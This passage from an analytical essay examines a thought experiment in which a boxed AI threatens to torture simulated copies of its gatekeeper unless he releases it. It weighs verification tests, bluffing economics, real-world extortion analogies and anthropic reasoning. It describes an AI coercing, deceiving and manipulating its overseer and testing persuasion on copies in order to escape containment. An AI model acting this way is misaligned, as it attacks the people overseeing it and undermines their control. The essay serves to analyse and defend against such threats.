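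| A good behavioural model of Dave | 40% | About 1 in 9,500 |
| An emulation of Dave | 50% | About 1 in 1,000 |

The emulation is right only half the time because Dave's own brain is noisy, so he wouldn't always choose the same word if the moment were repeated.

A behavioural model is about a million times more likely than a stranger to predict correctly, so a correct prediction is excellent evidence that the AI can model Dave somehow. But an emulation is only about nine times more likely than a behavioural model to predict correctly. If Dave thought beforehand that the AI was 1,000 times more likely to have a behavioural model than an emulation, he should still think a behavioural model about 100 times more likely after a correct prediction. If the behavioural model could get 45% of words right instead of 40%, the factor of nine would fall to less than three. A longer test would distinguish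 an emulation that gets 50% right from a behavioural model that gets 40%, but not from one that also gets 50%.

These figures assume that the AI makes only one prediction and that the reply is hard to predict. A single Merkle root can hide thousands of different predictions, and the AI could reveal only the branch that turned out to be right, so Dave should insist on seeing the whole tree. He should also discount predictions of obvious replies. Many gatekeepers would type something very like "No, I'm not going to let you out of there", even though it is ten words long.

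People are more predictable than they think. Aaronson once wrote a program that guessed which key users would press next as they typed G's and H's in any order they liked. It only looked for simple patterns in their earlier key presses, but it was right about 70% of the time. At that rate, it would correctly predict ten presses in a row about 29 times as often as someone tossing a coin. He compares this with an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, with about 60% accuracy.

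Aaronson nevertheless thinks that a predictor would need a copy of you to be reliable in every situation. You could base a decision on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name had an odd or even number of letters, and the predictor would have to know the name.

### Memories, conversations and inspectors

Dave could turn Aaronson's example into a test. He writes twenty yes-or-no questions whose answers he has never told anyone, and the AI seals its answers before he hints at his. When the AI opens them, he compares them with his memories and keeps the result to himself. An AI guessing at random would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts.

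If the AI passes, it has information about Dave's past that he thought was private. It may have got this from a brain scan or from his sister. Having the information also doesn't show that the AI is running a copy, since a list of answers would be enough to pass. To catch a model that invents memories, as one trained on his diary might, Dave could add a few questions about things that never happened. But a developer could train a behavioural model to admit ignorance, so these questions would catch only a careless threatener.

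The AI might instead offer to let Dave talk to one of his copies, but asking the copy whether it is really Dave would be no use. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for future revival, quotes a respondent as noting that a faithful emulation of an emulation enthusiast would remain enthusiastic. By the same reasoning, a faithful copy of Dave, who doubts that software can feel anything, would insist that it wasn't software.

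The conversation also poses a problem that does not seem to have been discussed in print. If Dave asks the questions and the copy answers them, their experiences differ, so Dave can't be that copy. To keep their experiences matched, the AI would have to tell each of them that the other was the copy. Dave would then type "What colour was our front door?" and receive the same question in reply. But a program that repeated whatever he typed would produce the same conversation. To rule that out, the AI would have to seal the copy's message before Dave sent his own, which would make the message another sealed prediction.

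A trusted inspector could learn more than Dave can from any of these demonstrations. She could read P, check whether S looks like a human brain, run the simulation on inputs she chose, and see whether it was still running. She couldn't tell whether the simulation was conscious, and she would still need data from Dave to tell whether it was him. Dave would also have to be sure that the inspector was real, because if he is a copy, the AI wrote her report.

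### A copy reads the proof too

The same problem affects all the evidence Dave can look at. If he is a copy, his computer, the proof and the message "proof accepted" are all part of the simulation, so the AI can make that message appear whether or not there is a valid proof. This might seem to make a proof worthless to someone who may be a copy.

Checking the proof still has some value, at least as evidence that copies exist. The argument for this doesn't come from a published source. If Dave is a copy, a copy exists, however badly the AI has deceived him about the proof. If he is the original, his computer is real, and its check is as reliable as the method it uses. So the check can mislead him about whether copies exist only if he is the original and the method has failed.

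How much Dave should conclude from the message depends on how often an AI without copies could get a proof accepted. Suppose he starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that matching copies exist, and that he would certainly see the message if they did. If an AI without copies had only a 1 in 500 million chance of getting a proof accepted, the message should make him almost certain that copies exist. But that figure covers only lies about what P did, and an AI could also lie about what P is. If it could pass off a made-up brain as Dave's 1% of the time, the message should raise his credence only to about 9%. If it could do so every time, the message should not change his credence at all.

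The message is much weaker evidence of how many copies there are. Suppose the AI claims a million, and Dave thinks it equally likely that there are a million or only three. If there are a million, the AI can prove it to everyone. If there are three, the original's computer will reject the proof, but the AI can show all three copies a false message of acceptance. Dave can't tell which of the four he is before the result appears, so he would have a 3/4 chance of seeing the message if there were only three copies. Seeing it should therefore raise his credence that there are a million from 50% to only about 57%.

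An AI that wants to be released has a reason not to cheat in this way, because it needs the original to give in and the original would see the proof fail. If he knew what the AI had shown the copies, he could also infer that he wasn't one of those who had seen it succeed. A rational AI would therefore try to show its copies exactly what the original sees. If Dave were sure it was doing this, the message would be good evidence for the number too. But the AI may have made some copies for a different purpose, such as testing which arguments work before it tries them on Dave, and it could show those copies anything.

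There is even less support for the AI's claim that it will torture copies who refuse and spare those who don't. If Dave is the original, the proof covers only simulations that have already run. If he is a copy, he is relying on the word of an AI that has already deceived him about where he is. It might torture every copy, or switch them all off after they answer.

A passed check can even be evidence that Dave is a copy. If he knows that proving a full emulation takes far more than 100,000 chips with known methods, but sees such a proof from a box with only that many, he should suspect either that somebody has found a much better method or that the AI couldn't have shown this proof to the original Dave.

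### Testing from the inside

Dave might try to find out directly whether he is in a simulation. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson says that when people ask him about this, he asks whether they mean a simulation he could hope to learn about by examining the facts. A simulation run by a boxed AI might be of that kind, since the AI has limited hardware and may have to simplify some details.

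One possible test is a hard computation. Bostrom notes that a simulator can't make up the workings of a computer as freely as other microscopic details, because users can check the results, and may have to simulate it down to its individual logic elements. Suppose Dave has access to 1,000 chips and gives them a problem that takes ten minutes to solve but has an answer that is easy to check. At $2 per chip per hour, the AI would have to spend about $333 on solving it for each copy, compared with $0.17 on running a one-chip copy for five minutes. For three million copies, the total would be about $1 billion. (This estimate, like the ones that follow, is not from a published source.)

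The AI could save most of this money if every copy chose the same problem, so Dave needs to choose one at random. If he rolls dice, the AI decides how they land in the simulation and can pick a problem it has already solved. He would do better to make up a long string of digits in his head, where noise would lead different copies to different strings. But he can't enforce a deadline, because the AI can pause a copy for a month while it works on the answer, and the copy will see the answer arrive on time.

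Dave also has to check the answer without a computer, since a simulated computer can display "correct" for any answer. Suppose a colleague once multiplied two secret 50-digit primes together and had Dave memorise the 100-digit product. He now asks her for the two primes and multiplies them by hand. If he is in a simulation and the AI doesn't have the primes, it has to factor the product. But a modern computer can factor a 100-digit number in hours, and the AI has 100,000 chips. Dave has to do 2,500 single-digit multiplications, which would take him 83 minutes at two seconds each, before any adding up. If he gets one in every 1,000 wrong, there is a 92% chance that he makes at least one mistake. A wrong result would therefore be much stronger evidence that he made a mistake than that he is in a simulation.

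A larger number would be harder for the AI to factor, but also harder for Dave to check. His slowness gives him one small advantage, because simulating him for an hour and a half takes 18 times as much computing as simulating him for five minutes.

An unpredictable outside source doesn't help by itself. Dave could ask for tonight's lottery numbers, but a simulated copy of him would accept whatever numbers the AI invented, because the copy would have nothing to check them against. A digital signature could show that the numbers came from the lottery company, and a confined AI probably couldn't forge one. But nobody can verify a modern digital signature in their head in any reasonable time, and Dave's computer may be part of the simulation.

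A test might still succeed if the AI made a mistake and Dave noticed it. The AI could then rewind the scene or edit Dave's memory, which are Bostrom's two remedies. Rewinding takes little computation if Dave notices the mistake at once. If he discovers at the end of a long multiplication that the AI gave him the wrong primes, the AI has to return to the moment when it gave them to him and simulate the whole calculation again. It also has to keep a saved state from that moment until he finishes.

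Editing Dave's memory would avoid the repetition, but the AI would have to detect the thought and remove it, and nobody knows how to do either. Bostrom was writing about advanced civilisations that could track what every person in a simulated world believed. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second, which is 10^22 times as many as the AI's 100,000 chips could perform. The AI has far fewer minds to watch, but it would need to understand them just as well.

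No test would help a copy of Dave for long if the simulation edited his memory. He might find a flaw and realise he was in a simulation, but after the edit he would remember only that he had checked and found nothing wrong.

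## Would a threatener gain by running copies instead of bluffing?

Running copies of Dave takes hardware and electricity, while claiming to have run them costs almost nothing. If both affect him equally, an AI that only wants to get out of its box should bluff.

### The bluffing game

The following model doesn't come from a published source. A threatener gains v if the target yields, and pays c to run copies. A bluffer pays nothing. The original yields with probability y1 if the copies are real and y0 if they aren't. On average, running copies brings in y1 × v − c and bluffing brings in y0 × v, so running them pays only if

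(y1 − y0) × v > c.

Suppose v is 100, c is 10, y1 is 0.3 and y0 is 0.1. Running copies nets the threatener 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, and bluffing nets 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the threatener gains 10 more by running copies.

The gap between y1 and y0 has to come from something the original can observe, such as a proof that a bluffer couldn't produce. If he can't check anything, he sees the same words on the screen either way, and y1 equals y0. With both at 0.1, running copies brings in nothing and bluffing still brings in 10. With both at 0.9, the figures are 80 and 90. However gullible the target is, the threatener wastes c by running copies that he can't detect. (The copies' own decisions don't count, because a copy who gives in can't open the real box.)

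In the first example, the gap had to be more than c/v, or 10 percentage points. An AI that badly wanted to be free could gain from a much smaller gap. If it valued its release at $1 billion, and five minutes of one full emulation cost $3,300, a gap of four in a million would be enough. The cost of the copies would hardly matter to such an AI, but Dave would still have to be able to observe some difference between running them and bluffing.

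### Cheap talk and costly signals

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what someone can learn from cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort to send and may be false. They found that how much the receiver can learn depends on how far the sender and receiver want the same thing. A friend who shares your tastes has no reason to lie about a restaurant. Armstrong's AI would claim to have copies whether it had them or not, so Dave can't learn from the claim alone whether they exist.

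*Proactive Defense Against Physical Denial of Service Attacks using Poisson Signaling Games* (2017) contrasts games of this kind with games that also give the receiver a detector, which produces evidence about the sender. A computer that checks the AI's proofs would be a detector for Dave. Even without a detector, a sender may sometimes benefit from sending a message that reveals part of what it knows (Pawlick, 2017, *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*).

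This can happen when some messages are harder for a liar to send than for an honest sender. In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree could convince employers of a worker's ability even if it taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers found it harder to get. Expense alone isn't enough. If the AI wasted a million dollars' worth of computing to impress Dave, a bluffer could do the same.

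A bluffer would find it much harder to fake a proof that it had run a brain simulator. It could run the simulator on a made-up brain, but that takes as much computing as running it on Dave's, so an AI that had Dave's brain data might as well run the real copy. Only an AI that couldn't copy Dave would have a reason to use a made-up brain.

### Why carry out the punishment?

Once Dave has refused, torturing his copies won't change his answer, and it takes up chips that the AI could use for its next escape plan. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone whose threat has failed would usually rather not carry it out, so he needs a way to commit himself in advance. The AI could hand the punishment to a program that it couldn't stop. But the AI's operators could still stop the program, and Dave would have to know that the program existed.

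*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) describes a similar difficulty for thieves. Validators are people who lock up a deposit to help run the Ethereum blockchain. A thief who steals a validator's secret key can threaten to misuse it, which would make the network take part of the deposit as a penalty. He can easily prove he has the key by using it to sign an agreed text. But if carrying out the threat would leave him even slightly worse off, he has no reason to do it once the victim has refused.

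The thief could more credibly threaten to keep the deposit until the victim pays, since he wouldn't have to do anything if the victim refused. The AI can't do the same, because simulating torture takes computing power for as long as the torture lasts. Even if the AI tortured the copies first and offered to stop, it would have to keep using computing power to continue.

Running and punishing the copies before the real Dave sees the message wouldn't help the AI either. It would spend resources on a punishment he couldn't observe, and the threat would look the same to him without it.

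### Real and virtual kidnapping

Some criminals who demand ransom have no hostage. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* describes criminals who alter photos from social media and send them to relatives as proof that they are holding someone. Security Affairs' *FBI: Crooks manipulate online photos to fuel virtual kidnapping ransoms* reports that the pictures may lack the person's scars or tattoos, and that criminals may use timed messages to give relatives little chance to inspect them. Relatives can often expose the bluff by phoning the supposed hostage.

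Real kidnappers take on far more trouble and risk, and good evidence is valuable to them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Risky Business Kidnappers Target Global Executives* mentions cases in which someone accepted the first ransom demand too quickly and the money bought only proof that the hostage was alive. Families also send signals. In one negotiation described by the economist Anja Shortland (2016), the family first offered $40,000. After 16 days, the hostage's wife pawned her engagement and wedding rings to bring the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted. *The Price of a Life* explains that kidnappers release hostages only when they think they have got all the money available, so families need painful signals like this to convince them.

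Kidnappers also have a reason not to carry out their threats. Shortland told The Washington Times (2019) that "dead bodies are difficult to sell". She estimates that a hostage's risk of dying during negotiations over money is 9% without kidnap insurance and 2% with it, according to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*. Most hostages therefore survive, but the risk is large enough to frighten a family.

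Kidnapping shows that criminals will go to great expense to make a threat real when the target can check it. The victim's family knows that he is missing and can see whether he comes home. Dave mostly can't check the AI's threat, because he can't see whether any copies exist and the AI doesn't hand them over when he pays.

### Ransomware gangs that claim to have stolen data

Criminals use software called ransomware to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also claim to have copied the files and threaten to publish them. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) studied 452 attacks, 354 reported to the Dutch police and 98 to a company that helps victims. In 50.4% of them, it was still unknown whether the criminals had taken any data.

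Where the researchers were fairly confident about whether data had been stolen, 37.5% of victims paid after a theft and 28.9% paid when there had been none. If the ransoms were equal, this gap of 8.6 points would make a theft worthwhile when it cost less than 8.6% of the ransom. But gangs that had stolen data asked for much more, about €1.8 million on average after negotiation, compared with €135,000 for gangs that hadn't. Gangs may put more effort into robbing rich companies, which could explain some of the difference.

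The researchers also describe six negotiations in detail. In four, the gang offered no evidence and the victim wasn't convinced, though two of these victims paid anyway to get their files back. In another, the gang sent a list of stolen files. The victim had backups but paid to keep customers' data private. In the remaining case, the gang also sent a list, but the victim decided from it that the files weren't important and refused to pay. The gang then published them.

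Meurs and colleagues modeled ransom attacks as a game in which a gang can send the victim evidence that it stole data. Producing this evidence costs a bluffer more than a real thief. Only real thieves send it if the extra ransom it brings in covers their cost but not a bluffer's. If bluffers can fake it cheaply, both kinds send it and victims can't tell them apart. The researchers chose values to resemble real attacks, including a 60% chance that the gang has stolen data. A victim would then pay up to 20 if certain of a theft, 10 if certain there was none, and 16 if unable to tell, so bluffers gain from the uncertainty and real thieves lose. The researchers think the most likely outcome in practice is that gangs claim a theft whether or not there was one.

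Making bluffs more expensive can help the criminals. In another of the researchers' examples, raising the cost of false evidence from 2.5 to 7.5 increased a gang's average profit from 3.95 to 4.95. Bluffers stopped sending evidence, so victims believed the real thieves and paid them more. Better ways to prove that a computation was run could likewise help an AI that really had copies of Dave, and give it more reason to make them.

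A ransomware victim knows that an attack took place and may find traces of a theft in the company's logs. Publishing the stolen files takes little effort, and future victims can see that the gang did it. Torturing copies inside a box takes a lot of computing power, and the next gatekeeper can't see that it happened.

### "I recorded you"

The closest real equivalent to an uncheckable duplication threat is an email claiming that a hacker has recorded the recipient watching pornography. The sender threatens to show the video to the recipient's contacts unless paid in Bitcoin. Cisco Talos' *Anatomy of sextortion scam* confirms that the senders of the emails it examined had no such videos.

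*Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) analysed 4.3 million of these emails and traced payments to the Bitcoin addresses in them. It estimates that the scheme earned at least $1.3 million in 11 months. It also cites a price of $100 to $500 for sending a million spam emails, so one $500 payment can cover a million attempts. Making real recordings would require breaking into people's computers one at a time.

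Many of the emails quoted one of the recipient's real passwords to make the threat more convincing, though the senders didn't ask for more money when they had a password. The researchers checked a sample of the passwords against 21 public data leaks and found about 51% of them. Knowing a private password doesn't show that the sender has a video, and Dave should treat private details about his childhood with the same caution.

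Most of the addresses never received a payment. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues found payments to 245 of 12,533. Sophos' *Following the sextortion money* reports payments to 328 of nearly 50,000, and 261 of those received about $473,000 over five months. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, examined emails from June 2025 to June 2026 that demanded cryptocurrency, not all of them for extortion. Of the 2,539 addresses in those emails, 215 had received a total of $414,979. None of these studies shows what share of email recipients paid, because many emails can use the same address.

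These bluffs can be worth sending even if very few succeed, because the sender has millions of targets and loses nothing when one refuses. Armstrong's AI has one gatekeeper, Dave, who may switch it off. Suppose the AI loses s if he refuses. Bluffing then beats staying quiet only if y0 × v is greater than (1 − y0) × s. With y0 at 0.1 and v at 100, s has to be below about 11. Running copies, with y1 at 0.3 and c at 10, beats staying quiet if s is below about 29. An AI that expects Dave to leave it in the box forever, or to delete it anyway, may have so little to lose that even a poor bluff is worth trying.

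### Would it threaten someone it could predict?

A common objection to Armstrong's story is that an AI able to simulate Dave would know how he would respond. If he always switches off an AI that threatens him, it wouldn't make the threat. The objection works well when the gatekeeper reliably refuses and the AI has something to lose. If such a gatekeeper is threatened anyway, the AI most likely can't predict him, and then it probably can't copy him either.

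Running copies of Dave works less well if he is undecided, because noise in his brain would limit the AI to estimating the probability that he gives in. An AI facing deletion might also threaten him even if the chance of success were very small.

The AI could also test its threat on copies first, though this idea doesn't come from a published source. Suppose it threatens a thousand copies of Dave, and threatens the real Dave only if enough of them give in. If Dave is someone who would firmly refuse, the trial fails and the original never sees the threat. So if he knew that the AI worked this way and found himself reading the threat, he would have to conclude that he was one of the copies. He would still have good reason to refuse, because refusals in the trial protect the original. The AI would also gain nothing by punishing him, because nobody outside would know about the trial.

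### Searching for better words

Others object that an AI with copies of Dave wouldn't need to threaten him, because it could try different arguments on the copies until it found one that worked. Suppose it tests 1,000 messages, each on 100 copies for five minutes. At the earlier prices, using one-chip copies would cost about $17,000 and take five minutes on 100,000 H100s. Using full emulations would cost about $330 million and take 69 days on the same chips.

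A friendly argument might well work better than a threat, and would give Dave less reason to switch the AI off. But the search might show that he was most likely to give in to a threat. The AI could then threaten him, and its claim to have run copies would be true, although it had run them to test messages and not to punish anyone.

The AI could do this search with a behavioural model that predicts Dave's replies well enough, and the model wouldn't need to have experiences. The AI could therefore test thousands of messages without creating anyone Dave might be.

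### Refusing to look at the proof

Dave might do better by refusing to examine any proof. Being able to check can hurt him, because the AI's decision to run copies depends on whether he will look. Someone deciding alone isn't harmed by free information on average, because he can always ignore it. In the first example, an AI that expects Dave to check runs the copies, and he gives in 30% of the time. If it knows he won't check, it can only bluff. He then gives in 10% of the time, and he can't be a copy because none exist.

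This works only if the AI knows about Dave's policy before it runs the copies. Schelling noted that someone can avoid a threat by making himself unreachable, but that this doesn't help once the other side has committed itself. If the AI has already run the copies, Dave can't change how many it ran by closing his eyes.

The AI could respond by threatening to torture copies who refuse to look. But Dave has no more reason to believe this threat than the original one unless he looks at evidence for it, which he can also refuse to do. An AI that had already committed to punishing refusal could still do so, even though it would gain nothing from Dave. Each side therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows.

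Dave may be too curious to stick to his policy, but his employers could enforce it. A proof like OpenVM's is roughly 400,000 characters as text, so a limit of 10,000 characters per conversation would block it, though a sealed prediction would still fit.

A target who won't look at the proof may miss evidence that would help them refuse the demand, as it helped the ransomware victim who found that the stolen files weren't important. Dave's employers could reduce this risk by having an inspector examine the proof without telling him the result. If the inspector can't open the box, frightening her won't get the AI out.

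### Reasons to run copies anyway

A threatener may get something from the copies besides a more convincing threat. If that benefit is worth b, the threatener gains by running them whenever (y1 − y0) × v + b is greater than c. If c is 10 and b is 12, the threatener gains even if Dave can't check anything.

Running copies might help the AI learn about its target. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, point out that criminals find it hard to judge what stolen files are worth. Similarly, the AI may not know what Dave fears most or how much he would risk to avoid it. It could find out by experimenting on copies, though a good behavioural model might again be enough.

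A threatener with many targets may also want a reputation for not bluffing. Meurs and colleagues found that a gang could profit over many attacks from a reputation for stealing data, even when real theft earned it no more than bluffing in any one attack. One company that investigated an attack found no evidence of theft but noted that the gang was "well known for exfiltrating data". GuidePoint Security's *Awkward Adolescence Increased Risks Among Immature Ransomware Operators* concludes from the firm's own experience and discussions with others that small, immature gangs are much more likely to deceive their victims or extort them again.

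Suppose torturing Dave's copies would use resources the AI values at 50, and news of it would make each later target 5 percentage points more likely to yield. With v at 100, the AI would expect to gain 5 more from each later target, so it would need more than ten of them to gain overall. It would also have to prove to them that the torture took place. An AI that only wants to leave its box needs just one gatekeeper to give in, and has less use for a reputation after that.

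The threatener might instead have committed itself in advance to carrying out all its threats. It can gain on average from such a rule if enough targets yield because of it, even though each punishment is a loss. But if targets don't know about the rule, the threatener takes those losses and gets nothing in return. It might follow the rule anyway, as some people carry out their threats from pride.

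Finally, the threatener may enjoy making the copies suffer. Malice would explain why it ran them even though it couldn't prove they existed, and why it would punish them after a refusal. But a malicious threatener would also have a reason to torture the copies who gave in, so the more malicious Dave thinks the AI is, the less he can expect to gain by opening the box.

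## How much should a target believe a claim it cannot check?

Suppose the AI tells Dave that it is running a million copies of him and offers no proof. Dave can work out how far the claim should change his mind with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence. He divides the probability that an AI with copies would make this threat by the probability that an AI without copies would make it, then multiplies his earlier odds that the copies exist by the result.

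Suppose Dave put the odds that a million matching copies existed at 1 to 10,000,000 before he got the message. He thinks an AI with copies would make the threat half the time, and an AI without them 5% of the time. The threat is then 10 times likelier if the copies exist, so the odds rise to 1 to 1,000,000. But bluffing takes the AI almost no effort, so 5% is probably too low. If an AI without copies would also make the threat half the time, Dave's odds should stay where they started. The threat could even be evidence against the copies, because an AI that had them could have used them to find a friendlier argument. If it would therefore make the threat only 10% of the time, while an AI without copies would still make it half the time, hearing the threat should make Dave think copies are about five times less likely.

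### From "copies exist" to "I am a copy"

Let p be Dave's credence that N matching copies exist, after he hears the threat but before he asks which individual he is. For simplicity, suppose that otherwise there are no copies. Dave then gives credence 1 − p to a world with one person in his position and credence p to a world with N + 1 such people.

One approach leaves these credences alone and divides each world's share equally among the people in Dave's position there. Each person in the world with copies gets p/(N + 1), and N of them are copies, so

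credence in being a copy = pN/(N + 1).

The other approach first multiplies each world's credence by the number of people in Dave's position there. The world without copies gets 1 − p and the world with copies gets p(N + 1), which add up to 1 + pN. The copies account for pN of this total, so

credence in being a copy = pN/(1 + pN).

The table compares this weighted formula with the unweighted one when p is one in a million.

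| Matching copies, if there are any | Unweighted credence in being a copy | Weighted credence in being a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 1 in 1.2 million | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | About 1 in a million | 1 in 2 |
| 1 billion | About 1 in a million | 99.9% |

If Dave cares only about himself and the AI claims a million copies, he should refuse under the unweighted formula unless the torture is about a million times as bad as surrender, but give in under the weighted formula if the torture is any worse than surrender. A conscientious gatekeeper who thinks the release would be worse than his own torture should refuse on either formula.

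Elga's rule is compatible with both formulas, because it compares only individuals in the same world, and both formulas give those individuals equal credence. The weighted formula also doesn't imply the wider claim he rejects, that all indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence. If p is one in a million, the formula makes being Dave in the world without copies about a million times as likely as being any particular individual in the world with them. The copies together receive a large share of the credence only because there are so many of them.

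### Does existing count as evidence?

The weighted formula follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Bostrom named but rejects. Under SIA, other things being equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. For Dave, the observers who matter are those in his position.

Its main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* reports Bostrom's definition of SSA, which is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Whoever applies SSA has to decide who belongs to that class. If Dave includes only people in exactly his position, SSA gives the unweighted formula.

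If Dave includes everyone on Earth in his reference class, SSA gives almost the same answer as SIA. One person in eight billion is in his position if there are no copies, and about a million in eight billion are if there are a million copies. He is therefore about a million times more likely to find himself in this position if the copies exist, and his credence that he is a copy comes to almost exactly one half. This calculation doesn't come from a published source. To keep the unweighted answer, Dave has to both reject SIA and defend a narrow reference class.

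Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. In 2100, physicists have two candidates for a theory of everything. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The evidence so far favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers about a trillion times more likely.

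Dave is in a similar position if he uses the weighted formula. The AI can make him more afraid just by naming a bigger number, unless his p falls in proportion, as some philosophers think it should.

The best reply for SIA is that rejecting it leads to something worse. Suppose Dave knows that somebody will toss a fair coin tomorrow. If it lands tails, they will run a million copies of him who relive today, and if it lands heads, they will run none. This evening, he learns from a message he knows to be reliable that he is the original. On the unweighted approach, he was certain to be the original if the coin lands heads, but had only about a one in a million chance of being the original if it lands tails. That approach therefore implies he should now be 99.9999% confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. On the weighted approach, his credence in heads returns to one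 half.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* makes this argument with a sleeper whom researchers will wake infinitely many times, unless tonight's poker game produces ten royal flushes in a row. If she rejects SIA and learns that this is the first day, she must be certain the flushes will come. Ćirković answers similar complaints by separating an event's physical chance from the credence someone with limited information should have in it. That distinction doesn't help much here, because Dave knows the coin's chance, and nothing that depends on how it lands has happened yet.

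The same paper defends the presumptuous philosopher, arguing that a world with more people is more likely to contain any particular person. Finding that you exist is therefore ordinary evidence for such a world, much as surviving records are evidence that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. It also argues that SSA can be just as presumptuous. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans exactly like us, a believer in SSA would have to tell them their data were wrong, because he would be so unlikely to have been born this late if they were right.

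Its last point is that nobody should be certain of SIA, so the physicists should still run their experiment. That uncertainty doesn't help Dave much. Suppose he gives SIA only a 10% chance of being right and uses the unweighted formula otherwise. Averaging the two answers for a million copies gives him a 5% credence in being a copy. If he cares only about himself, he should then give in once the torture is more than 19 times as bad as surrender.

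### What "one in a million" means

Dave might be committed to the weighted answer even if he rejects SIA. Thomas proves that your odds of being simulated are at least the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people you would expect *if you were unsimulated*. He assumes only that people within a world are equally likely to be you if your evidence doesn't distinguish them.

The following application to Dave isn't from a published source. Suppose Dave thinks that if he is the original, there is a one in a million chance that the AI has made a million copies of him. The expected number of copies is then one, so his odds of being a copy are even.

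Dave can keep the much lower answer only if "one in a million" is his credence in copies before he supposes anything about who he is, which is what p means in the unweighted formula. In that case, his credence in a million copies has to fall to about one in a trillion when he supposes that he is the original. But what Dave knows about the AI comes from its design documents, its electricity meter and what other AIs have done, and he would normally assume that these are real when he estimates the chance of copies. That assumption is close to supposing that he is the original, so his estimate is more naturally the kind that leads to even odds.

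### Is equal credence compulsory?

Both formulas depend on Elga's rule that a person should give equal credence to being the original and to being each copy. He derives it from a story in which a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads decides whether Al or his duplicate wakes, which he compares with a version in which both wake however the coin lands.

Elga claims that someone who wakes alone should still give heads a credence of 10%, because he has learned nothing about the toss. His evidence is the same as if both had woken and he had then learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. If learning this leaves his credence in heads at 10%, it follows algebraically that he must have thought it equally likely beforehand that he was Al or the duplicate.

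Azhar and colleagues object that the waker has learned something. He used to be sure that he was Al and no longer is, and he now knows that who he is depends on how the coin landed. Suppose that if both had woken, Al would have been 90% confident of being Al. The probability that the coin landed heads and he is Al was then 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, and the probability that it landed tails and he is the duplicate was 0.9 × 0.1, also 9%. Once he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began by giving equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove.

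They conclude that Al can start with any credence in being Al without contradicting himself. They still consider equal credence a reasonable default when he has no reason to favour either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans. In an email exchange they summarise, Elga suggested avoiding the circularity by taking the disputed claim about the coin as a premise instead of defending it. The claim would then have to be plausible in its own right, and they disagree with Elga that it is.

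A Bayesian may therefore give extra weight to being the original. Suppose Dave thinks he is w times as likely to be the original as to be any particular copy. If he knows that N copies exist, his credence in being one is N/(N + w). If w is 1,000 and there are five copies, that credence is about 0.5%, which he can almost ignore. But with a million copies it is 99.9%, and he would need a w of a million to bring it down to one half. It's hard to see what could justify so high a w. His copies would also start with the same w, which would mislead them all.

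### Limits and doubts

A limit on the number of copies reduces Dave's weighted credence most. Suppose the AI could have run no more than 1,440 full emulations, the number that 100,000 chips can run in a day. With p at one in a million, Dave's weighted credence that he is one of them is about 1 in 700, compared with one half if there were a million copies.

But the limit protects him only if he is very sure of it. When the number of copies is uncertain, the weighted odds of being a copy equal the average number of copies that Dave expects. A one in a million chance of 1,440 copies adds 0.00144 to that average. Suppose he also allows a one in a billion chance that the AI has run a billion copies, either by finding a method that needs far less computation or by taking over a great deal of outside hardware. That adds 1 to the average and raises his credence in being a copy to about one half,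 almost entirely because of a possibility he considers a thousand times less likely than the first. On the unweighted formula, the extra possibility adds only about one in a billion to his credence.

Dave also has to estimate p itself. He could give each condition of the threat a probability and multiply them, but this works only if the probabilities are independent. Suppose he considers each of five conditions on its own and gives each a one in ten chance: the AI has the information it needs, its copies match, they have experiences, it can run enough of them, and it would punish refusal. Multiplying gives 1 in 100,000.

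That would be correct only if the conditions were independent, and several of them could have the same cause. An AI that had obtained a complete record of Dave's brain would probably be very advanced, and so more likely to meet the other conditions. If meeting the first condition raised the probability of each of the other four to one half, the product would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1 in 160. Multiplying as if the conditions were independent would have made the threat seem 625 times less likely than it was.

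The mistake can also make Dave's estimate too high. The AI can run a million copies in that box only if each one takes little compute, and low-compute copies are less likely to match Dave or to feel anything. He might think it 50% likely that the AI can run a million copies and 50% likely that its copies are conscious, but only because he is imagining low-compute copies in the first case and full emulations in the second. Multiplying those figures gives a 25% chance of a million conscious copies, but if low-compute copies have a 10% chance of being conscious, the correct figure is 5%.

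Doubt about the punishment reduces the harm that Dave can expect to avoid by giving in. It shouldn't change p, because a copy is still a copy if nobody punishes him. The reduction depends on how much more likely a copy is to suffer if he refuses than if he gives in. If Dave thinks the AI would torture 51% of the copies who refuse and 50% of those who give in, surrendering lowers a copy's risk of torture by only one percentage point. Even if Dave is as likely to be a copy as not, he should hold out unless the torture is more than 100 times as bad as surrender.

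### Rival copies

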